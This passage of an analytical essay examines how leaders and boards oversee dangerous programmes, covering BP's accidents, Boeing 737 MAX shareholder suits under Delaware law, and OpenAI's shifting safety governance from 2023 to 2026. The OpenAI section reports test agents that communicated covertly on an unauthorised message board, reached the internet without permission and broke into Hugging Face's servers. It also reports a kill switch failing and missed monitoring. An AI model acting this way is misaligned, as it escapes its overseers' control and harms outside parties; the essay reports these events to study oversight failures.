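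Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who wrote books about both accidents, assigns responsibility in much the same way. He argues that an organisation's culture follows from what its top managers pay attention to, measure and fund, a view the U.S. Chemical Safety Board adopted in its report on Texas City. On this argument, Hayward's speeches mattered less than the bonus formula and his committee's agenda.

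Hopkins also studied a visit that four managers from BP and Transocean made to the *Deepwater Horizon* on the day of the blowout, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that cost a day's work. They looked into the drillers' cabin while the crew was puzzling over the pressure test, saw a discussion under way and continued their tour. One of them later asked whether the test had gone well and got a thumbs-up. Elsewhere on the rig they looked for hazards that could make people trip or fall. The managers had time and all of them knew drilling, but they missed the danger because they had come to look at personal safety. Hopkins thought a useful visit would have started with a question about the well, such as how the crew knew that the test had worked.

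Everyone on board also had the right to stop the job if they thought it unsafe, and nobody used it to halt the switch to seawater. Stop authority protects people from dangers they can recognise, but the crew at Macondo believed the test had succeeded, so they saw nothing to stop. Someone with no interest in finishing the well that day needed to check the readings, and BP did not require that.

### After Hayward

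BP's own investigation, published in September 2010, listed eight failures and attributed them to several companies. Hayward emphasised the bad cement, which was Halliburton's work. But in 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent and assigned 67 per cent of the blame to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton.

Bob Dudley replaced Hayward on 1 October 2010. He created a central safety division with its own staff inside the operating businesses and the power to intervene in their work, and he based that quarter's bonuses entirely on safety. In November Bowman, the former head of Naval Reactors, joined the board, three and a half years after the Chemical Safety Board had told BP to find a director with that kind of expertise. Like Hayward, Dudley could not follow hundreds of wells himself, but he made these changes within weeks, using powers that Hayward had also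 held. The changes brought back some of the layers of assurance that Hayward had complained about.

BP has not had another accident on the scale of either disaster, though such events are too rare for that to prove much. In September 2022 naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, escaped and caught fire at the refinery BP operated in Toledo, Ohio, killing two workers. The Chemical Safety Board's report on the accident referred to Texas City, according to the board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025).

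## Boeing's 737 MAX and the legal duty to oversee

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board could urge company directors to oversee dangerous plants but could not make them. American company law lets shareholders sue directors who fail to oversee such risks, and Boeing's shareholders have done so twice over the 737 MAX. The first case, which followed two crashes that killed 346 people, ended in a $237.5 million settlement. The second followed a 2024 flight in which part of a MAX's side blew out. A judge dismissed it in August 2026, largely because the directors had by then been receiving many safety reports.

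### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019 another MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa and killed 157.

The MAX was a new version of a 1960s airliner. Its larger engines sat further forward and tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the tail to push the nose down again. On both flights, the single sensor MCAS relied on gave false readings, and the software kept forcing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The company later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about when the software would operate. Airlines wanted an aircraft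 that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if its pilots needed that training.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was an engineer who had spent his career at the company, and he also chaired its board. In mid-November 2018 newspapers reported that Boeing had not told airlines about MCAS. Muilenburg assured the directors that the reports were wrong and the MAX was safe. The directors did not hold a call about the first crash until 23 November, 25 days after it, and attendance was optional. In February they decided to put off any investigation of their own until the official ones had finished. The second crash came within weeks. David Calhoun, the lead independent director, then told reporters that the board had met within 24 hours to consider grounding the aircraft, but it had not, according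 to evidence later put to the court.

Before the first crash, the directors lacked information because engineers' doubts about MCAS never reached them. Missing information explains much less of what they did afterwards. They knew that a new aircraft had crashed and that its software was under suspicion, and a compulsory call in the first week would have taken each of them an hour or two. Instead they relied on Muilenburg, who set their agenda, supplied their information and had the strongest reason to reassure them. He did not investigate far himself. He told Congress in October 2019 that he had learned early that year of messages in which a Boeing pilot worried about having misled regulators. He had left them to the company's lawyers.

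### How the duty grew

Boeing, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Directors owe their duties to the company, so shareholders who accuse them of neglect sue on its behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company, not to the families of those killed in the crashes. Shareholders must normally first ask the board to sue. A court excuses them from asking if too many of the directors could not judge the request fairly, for instance because they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Most cases end at this preliminary stage.

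Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for bad faith, which here means knowingly neglecting their job. Suits over poor oversight therefore depend much more on the directors' intentions than on how well they did the job.

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors had no need to search for wrongdoing unless something made them suspicious. Allen (1996), the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, went further in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, writing that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that brings them information about wrongdoing. Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, had paid doctors who referred patients to it, and the resulting criminal case and claims cost it about $250 million. Allen wrote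 that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make directors liable, and he thought Caremark's directors had very probably done nothing wrong.

The settlement the judge was reviewing required the full board to discuss changes in health-care rules twice a year, and a new committee of four directors to meet at least four times a year. Shareholders were therefore already bargaining for time on directors' agendas.

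The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in 2006 and gave it two parts. Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. For years almost no plaintiff won such a case. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the courts' description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

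The case that revived the duty to oversee, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had spread listeria and killed three people. Because the company made little else, the Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical". Yet no committee was responsible for it, and nothing required managers to tell the directors about contamination. Managers reported on operations in general and chose whether to mention food safety. In a passage that JD Supra quotes, the court wrote that the duty "would be a chimera" if such reporting were enough.

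### What was missing at Boeing

Two years later Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, a judge of the Court of Chancery, let the suit against Boeing's directors go ahead. At that stage a judge takes the shareholders' account as true, and this one drew heavily on Boeing's own board papers. By that account, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee, which dealt with risk, concentrated on finance. The board set aside no regular time for safety and had no rule requiring managers to report on it. Directors therefore heard about safety only when managers chose to raise it, and what they heard was mostly favourable or about strategy. Employees had no channel for taking safety complaints to the directors.

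The directors pointed out that they had often discussed the MAX and that the FAA had certified it. But their discussions had been about cost, production and competition with Airbus, and a regulator's approval of an aircraft does not give directors their own reporting system. Zurn also held that the Lion Air crash was a warning that the board had ignored. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places her decision in a series of cases in which a product disaster exposed a company's independent directors to personal liability.

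The parties settled in November 2021, before trial, on terms set out in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), the ruling that dismissed the second suit. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, about a day and a half of its revenue. The board agreed to maintain an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, which it had first formed in 2019. A new safety organisation would report to the chief engineer and to that committee. At least three directors had to know about aviation, engineering or product safety, and the same person could no longer be both chief executive and chairman.

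The last of these terms addresses a weakness exposed in the winter of 2018, which was that a chief executive who also chairs the board decides how much time the board spends on his own mistakes.

### Officers

Directors work part-time and depend on full-time officers for information. Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, extended the duty of oversight to those officers. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring sexual harassment and of committing it himself. Laster held that officers must try to set up information systems in their own areas, watch for warnings, and either deal with them or report them upwards. An officer's duty is generally limited to that area, but an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot ignore it because it falls outside that area.

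On paper, this rule is useful for a company with a high-risk programme. It gives the programme's full-time head a personal duty to report bad news upward, and it gives the same duty to the managers in between, who might prefer to soften the news. But an officer is liable only for bad faith, and a board may rely on what an officer tells it if it has no reason to doubt the officer. The directors are therefore probably not liable if an officer hides a danger well.

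It is unclear how much the ruling matters in practice. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the whole case five weeks later because the shareholders had not asked the board to sue Fairhurst and had no good excuse for not asking. The directors had responded to the harassment reports, and Paul Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* quotes the court as saying, "What they have to do is make a good faith effort."

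### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel came off the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX at about 15,000 feet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries.

The fuselage had come from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To replace them, workers at Boeing's factory near Seattle had to open the door plug, which meant removing the four bolts that held it. None of them had experience with door plugs. They fixed the rivets and closed the plug without the bolts. They left no record of opening it, so no inspector checked it.

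Pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued 25 current and former directors and officers. The board's oversight had changed a great deal since the crashes.

| | Before the 2018 and 2019 crashes | Before the door plug failed |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | None responsible for aircraft safety | Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise |
| Board agenda | No regular time for safety | Safety discussed at every meeting |
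| Reports | At managers' discretion | Regular reports on risks, incidents, repairs and staff complaints |
| Serious incidents | No set procedure | To reach the directors within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Result in court | Case went ahead | Case dismissed |

The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, including several times in the days after the blowout. If each meeting lasted three hours, the committee spent about half an hour a week on the safety of everything Boeing made. That is far more than before, but about a ninth of the time a chief executive with six equal priorities could give each one.

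The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from the board's papers. The directors knew that the workforce was inexperienced after the pandemic, that Spirit's parts kept arriving with defects, and that workers were doing repairs out of sequence. They also knew that employees were signing off work incorrectly. In 2023 managers told the directors that this problem had not improved in two years, despite new training and software.

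Inexperienced staff, a defective part, an unplanned repair and a missing record all contributed to the blowout. Zurn nevertheless found no bad faith. She treated staffing, defects and repairs as business risks, which Delaware leaves to directors' judgement, unlike breaches of the law. The reports on incorrect sign-offs described managers working on the problem and contained no call for the board to act. Other warnings, such as those about debris left inside aircraft, were unrelated to the door plug.

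The shareholders came closest to making their case with the records of removed parts. The board's papers for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The Justice Department later stated that the FAA had acted against Boeing repeatedly since 2019 over the company's policy on removing parts. But the shareholders could not show that directors knew what the notices were about. Directors might have found out quickly by asking, but the law did not require them to ask.

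They also argued that Boeing could not meet its production schedule safely. Zurn answered that monthly targets are business decisions, and that Boeing had postponed increases when problems arose. She contrasted Boeing with Massey Energy, a coal company. Shareholders there had accused the chief executive of knowingly breaking mine safety law to save money, and a court had found the claim plausible.

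The duty therefore applies very unevenly to the three ways in which oversight fails. Directors who never make time for a central danger can be liable because they have built no system for overseeing it. If a warning does not reach them, they are liable only if they made no real effort to receive such warnings. If they know of a danger and put production first, the court will usually defer to them unless they knew the company was breaking the law. They do not have to understand the engineering or judge it well, provided they were honestly trying. Yet schedule and budget pressure caused much of the harm at NASA and BP, and Delaware law mostly leaves decisions made under such pressure alone.

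### Does the law reward paperwork?

Critics say that a board can satisfy this duty by commissioning reports, holding meetings and keeping good minutes, whether or not anyone learns anything from them. Lawyers' advice gives this criticism some support. After the 2021 ruling, Weil (2021) told directors that overseeing safety was important, and that for litigation it was perhaps even more important to document the oversight in a form they could give to shareholders.

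The 2026 dismissal makes the criticism harder to reject. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and the judge agreed. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who should pay damages, but it also describes the problem Simon raised in 1971, of having too much to read. A board that receives dozens of warnings, each with a plan attached, has trouble seeing which plan isn't working. Under Delaware law, the number of warnings also helps protect the board from liability.

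Boeing's board responded faster to the door plug failure than to the Lion Air crash. After Lion Air, the directors took 25 days to hold an optional call. After the door plug failed, the safety committee met within a day and twice more in the following week, and some of its members were inspecting the factory by 18 January. By then the board had a safety committee, a channel for safety reports and a habit of discussing safety, all of which it had been faulted for lacking in the 2021 case. Required reports also limit what managers can keep to themselves. Blue Bell's managers had been free to decide whether to tell their board about contamination.

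Zurn also argues that if judges treated every report of a problem as evidence against the directors who received it, a careful board would ask for fewer reports. She was unwilling to decide with hindsight whether 38 aircraft a month had been too many, and a judge is poorly placed to do that. These arguments justify the limits of the duty, but they don't show that the reports were any good, since a report can arrive on schedule, as Browne's annual safety report at BP did, and still be inadequate.

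Someone has to check whether the safety system works below the boardroom, and at Boeing a panel of outside experts did. Congress had ordered the FAA to convene the panel after the crashes, and it interviewed more than 250 people before reporting in February 2024. It found a disconnect between what senior managers said about safety and what the rest of the workforce understood. Boeing had written new safety procedures, but many employees could not explain them. The panel also found that Boeing engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf could still face retaliation, because managers had influence over their pay and careers. This was a milder form of NASA's old arrangement, in which programmes paid for their own safety staff. A board report on how many people had completed the training would not necessarily show any of these problems.

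### New leaders and a production cap

Muilenburg lost the chairmanship in October 2019 and his job as chief executive that December. Calhoun, who had been on the board throughout the MAX's development, replaced him. In March 2024, under pressure from airlines after the blowout, Calhoun announced that he would leave, the chairman said he would not seek re-election, and the head of the commercial aircraft business left immediately. Steve Mollenkopf, an engineer who had run the chipmaker Qualcomm, became chairman.

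Kelly Ortberg, a mechanical engineer who had run the aircraft-parts maker Rockwell Collins, took over as chief executive in August 2024. He based himself in Seattle, near the factories, though Boeing had moved its headquarters away in 2001. He said the company would do better to take on less and do it well, and it sold much of its flight-navigation software business. Of all the changes at Boeing, these most directly affect the chief executive's own attention, because he is closer to the factories and has fewer other things to attend to. Boeing also bought back most of Spirit, the maker of the faulty fuselage, in December 2025. That puts the work under Boeing's control but gives its managers more to oversee.

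The government's outside checks were uneven. In 2021 Boeing avoided prosecution over the crashes by agreeing, among other things, to improve its compliance. After the blowout, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken that agreement and negotiated a guilty plea. A federal judge rejected the deal, remarking that after three years of government monitoring it was still unclear what Boeing had done to breach the agreement. In May 2025 the department settled for an agreement not to prosecute, under which Boeing paid the families of the crash victims another $444.5 million.

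Within three weeks of the blowout, the FAA directly limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and its auditors later listed 97 alleged rule breaches at Boeing and Spirit. The FAA kept that limit until October 2025, when it raised it to 42. Boeing's directors could have chosen a slower rate themselves, and Delaware law would have protected them whichever rate they chose. The limit meant that for 21 months they could not trade safety for output above 38 aircraft a month, regardless of how reports reached them or how closely they read them.

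## OpenAI: who has overseen safety, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, is a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its staff test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might act against its operators' instructions. Oversight of this work changed hands several times between 2023 and 2026. In July 2026, during the latest handover, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Some employees had seen signs of trouble six weeks earlier.

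The leader of an organisation that runs a refinery or a virus laboratory has to divide their time between it and the rest of the organisation's work. At OpenAI the dangerous programme is the main business, so the chief executive, Sam Altman, could hardly neglect it. But he could concentrate on building and funding new models and leave their safety to others.

### What the first board heard

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had a duty to put the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity ahead of investors' interests. The board dismissed Altman that November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he had his job back within five days.

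Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In a 2024 interview transcribed in Marcus's *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, she said that Altman had several times misinformed the directors about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, gave another example. Microsoft had let people in India use an early version of ChatGPT that had not been through a required safety review. Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning this, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard of it only when an employee took her aside as she left the meeting.

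If these accounts are right, the directors had time to oversee safety but lacked the information to do so. At NASA and BP, warnings did not reach the chief executive, whereas by these accounts Altman received them and did not pass them to the board. The accounts come mostly from people who had fallen out with him. A law firm that reviewed his dismissal concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required it, though the firm produced no written report.

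### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, for use over four years. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, so the way a company allocates it shows its priorities.

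The team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation. The magazine did not name its sources for this figure. The shortfall may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when an even share of the four-year promise would have been about 4 per cent. If both percentages refer to the same total, the team still received less than half of that share.

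Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (reprinted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, so the leaders knew about his objections, and neither a lack of time nor missing information explains the outcome well. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do.

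Two smaller teams also closed. One, which studied whether OpenAI and the world were ready for much more capable AI, closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The other, Mission Alignment, closed in February 2026 after 16 months, when its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

### The committee Altman joined and left

Within days of Leike's departure, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on important safety decisions. Altman was a member and so helped review decisions he had made as chief executive. He left in September 2024, when the committee became an independent overseer with the power to delay a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman.

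Boeing made a similar change when it split the roles of chief executive and chairman. OpenAI's change removed a conflict of interest, but it also took away one of the few regular meetings at which Altman would have had to listen to safety concerns.

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn profits for investors but has a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on several conditions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the change, has tracked since. The committee stayed with the nonprofit and can require changes to a model or halt its release. Directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

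Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. This is the strongest evidence in favour of OpenAI's arrangements, because the committee did what NASA's headquarters safety chief failed to do during *Columbia*'s flight. OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it caught serious dangers or incomplete paperwork.

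### Altman hands over safety

In March 2026 Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". The Information reported this in an article available in full only to subscribers.

Altman gave up some of his duties because he was short of time. He told the New Yorker that he suffered from decision fatigue, and raising money on OpenAI's scale takes up much of a chief executive's week. He chose to give up overseeing safety because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and Google for customers and computing power, and he judged that money and data centres needed his attention more. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, dealt with the same pressure by keeping only one direct report.

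Delegating safety could still have been sensible. General Marshall gave up trying to follow the physics of the atomic bomb, and the project did not suffer. Whether delegation works depends on which decisions the leader reserves and how the leader learns what is going on. Under OpenAI's published safety framework, which dates from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a chosen delegate then makes the final decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Altman kept the formal authority over releases, but as he moved further from the people who had the information, more of the real authority passed to them.

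### Safety moves into research

Four months later OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the merger in a memo to staff that Wired reported on 10 July. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would temporarily replace him. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety.

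Chen wrote that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", and that release cycles had become faster and coordination harder. This is a serious argument for the merger. A safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch finds problems when they are hard to fix and the launch date is already set. A team that works alongside the researchers can change how they train the model. OpenAI later found that training had probably encouraged some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, and people close to the training had the best chance of noticing that early.

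Critics answer that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. The history of other dangerous programmes supports both sides, since Rickover and the shuttle's Ron Dittemore were each responsible for both production and safety, with very different results. Unlike Rickover, though, Glaese works for an organisation with a competitor about to launch a better product, and Chen gave faster releases as one of the reasons for the merger.

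The merger also changed who works on safety full-time. Heidecke did, but Glaese also runs research, so the most senior executive working only on safety now appears to be Jain.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. Goryachev wrote on a personal blog that OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team only that February. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, first repeated the newspaper's account and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its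 report.

The two sides agree that separate people are in charge of separate risks. Constantin objected that no single team had an overview of all of them any longer. OpenAI says Jain has that overview, which is workable if Jain has time to put it together.

### Who is responsible now

OpenAI's statements since July 2026 point to this division of responsibility:

| Person or body | Part in safety | Other duties |
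|---|---|---|
| Saachi Jain, head of safety | Manages the leaders for each type of risk | None announced |
| Mia Glaese, vice-president | Manages the safety teams | Research |
| Mark Chen, chief research officer | Announced the merger and sets up the teams | All of OpenAI's research |
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Makes or delegates the final decision on a release | Capital, supply chains, data centres and the rest of the company |
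| Safety and Security Committee | Can delay or halt a release | Its members are part-time directors |

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, may matter as much as anyone in the table. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* quotes an unnamed source who said in August that Brockman was meeting more teams across the company than ever, ahead of an expected stock market listing. Altman's deputy, the former chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer all left within about a month, as did several people who had worked on safety or ethics. In November The Information published a subscribers-only report, *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. Its headline suggests that who decides was still unsettled.

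### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when some of them went beyond the test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. These models were agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and they had been leaving one another messages on an improvised, unauthorised board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* show who could have known what.

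| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | Apparently did not tell senior safety or security leaders |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff | Let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | A system failure caused by the agents, followed by another alert | The security team and the leaders of incident response | Repaired the system and restarted the tests |
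| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party | The public | OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own models |
| 19–21 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | The security team, then OpenAI's leaders | Stopped the tests, traced the attack to OpenAI's models and announced it |

OpenAI first learned something was wrong 55 days before it linked its models to the attack. The leaders who handled the failure on 5 July did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had traced an alert to it eight days earlier. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". WIRED asked why the employees who knew had not told him and other executives. A spokesperson said only that, in hindsight, the company could have responded sooner.

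This looks mainly like a failure of information. The people who saw the early signs did not grasp their importance, and no rule required them to report what they saw. It resembles *Columbia*, where managers treated the lack of an objection as an answer to the engineers' open question.

OpenAI was already using software to monitor its models' written reasoning in much of its training and internal work, but not in this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI said it ran the test with weaker safeguards to see what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove restrictions on a model, but a poor one for leaving it unmonitored, because monitoring does not make a model less capable. OpenAI has not said who made this choice or whether they weighed the danger, so it could reflect an oversight or a preference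 for speed.

It is unclear whether the breach would have happened if Altman had kept direct oversight. With four and a half hours a week for safety, he could not have read every alert. But a single question, such as whether any model had reached the internet when it shouldn't have, would have had a clear answer by late May, though he might not have thought to ask it. Nothing public shows when he or Kolter's committee first heard of the message board, and Not For Private Gain lists this among the things OpenAI should disclose.

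Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the models' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore did not cover the decisions of May and June. After *Columbia* and Texas City, investigators spent much of their effort on this stage, when people further down knew of the problems and those at the top did not. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) put its own review under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee, although what the committee already knew is one of the open questions.

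### Who may stop a test

Chen announced the merger of safety into research before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible for the breach, so the merger was not a response to it. Afterwards, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Software now alerts researchers and security engineers directly when it classifies a model's behaviour as dangerous. For the most severe alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

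Under the 30-minute rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. On 27 June, by contrast, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test and did not find one. Linda Ham's colleagues at NASA likewise asked engineers to prove a "mandatory need" for photographs. The new rule also requires no time from top executives, so it works even when Altman is abroad raising money. But it covers only the most severe alerts, and the June alert may not have looked severe to the person or system that rated it.

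OpenAI also paused some training in August and moved staff to security and safety. On 26 August it wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. At the end of September the company delayed another new model and paused that model's training and testing. Toner, who now directs a research centre at Georgetown University, called this a good decision in an NPR interview reproduced in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She said OpenAI and its rivals were racing each other, and questioned whether the public could trust any company to weigh the risks properly with a competitor close behind.

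### Pace, people and one man's judgement

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that, in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care. Twelve launches in his three and a half years is an average of one every three and a half months.

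Robinson thought OpenAI habitually fixed problems after they appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face breach and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, who build in backups so that one failure or mistake does not cause a disaster. He considered staying to fight for this but found it nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. His complaint is partly about a lack of time, but it was staff who lacked it, because of the launch dates that leaders set. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

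The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, makes a harsher version of the charge, blaming the breach on a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds the state's allegation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up, which, if true, would help explain why the May warning was not acted on. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own models. No court has tested the state's claims.

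A chief executive with four and a half hours a week could review 80 such incidents in about four months, at an hour each. Kolter's committee would need longer, because its members have other jobs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. The conditions of the restructuring gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and it had not named one by September. A committee without staff can refuse a release when the company's reports show a problem, but it has little means of finding problems the reports leave out.

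The same group criticises OpenAI's safety framework as out of date. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached a "critical" level of danger. It then judged that Astra, which it released in September, might have reached that level in hacking, and devised the extra protections when the model was nearly ready. Leaders who write the rules that late have to do so under pressure to launch.

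Altman now accepts that some launches should wait. In September he told Fortune (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026) that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, a documented argument that people can monitor and control the model. He called the breach the company's biggest single wake-up call. Requiring a safety case reserves a specific decision for top leaders, as Truman did in August 1945 when he ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his authority. But Truman could tell whether anyone had dropped a bomb, while Altman would have to judge whether a long technical argument is sound, with help from people who also want to release the model.

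On The Verge's podcast Decoder in November, Toner said that if the future depends on one person being trustworthy, we are in bad shape, and she argued for structures that involve more people with different perspectives. Asked whether she would vote to dismiss Altman again, she answered "of course", according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026).

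OpenAI has since agreed to let more outsiders examine its models and safeguards from the inside. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they can access, including unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and OpenAI's researchers. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. The four firms' work could become an independent channel, because their findings reach the public without passing through Glaese or Chen.

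thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of firms but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In May and June 2026, the employees who had noticed the message board were the people an assessor would most have needed to hear from.

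## Anthropic: a chief executive with one direct report

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, directly manages one person, his chief of staff. Every other senior leader at the company, which makes the Claude AI models, reports to its president, his sister Daniela Amodei (Fore, 2026, *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff*). He told Bloomberg that the arrangement was "incredibly freeing". The average chief executive has about ten direct reports, which by Graicunas's formula means 5,210 relationships to manage. For Amodei, the formula gives one.

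Daniela Amodei runs the company day to day. She is not one of her brother's direct reports, so she presumably answers to the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists her as the board's chair. Boeing had to agree that its chief executive would no longer chair its board. Anthropic's chief executive doesn't chair its board either, but the executive who manages nearly all the company's leaders does. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, as the lead independent director.

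Sam Altman made time at OpenAI by giving up direct oversight of safety, whereas Amodei gave up managing people and still has to approve Anthropic's main safety decisions.

### Twenty hours a week on culture

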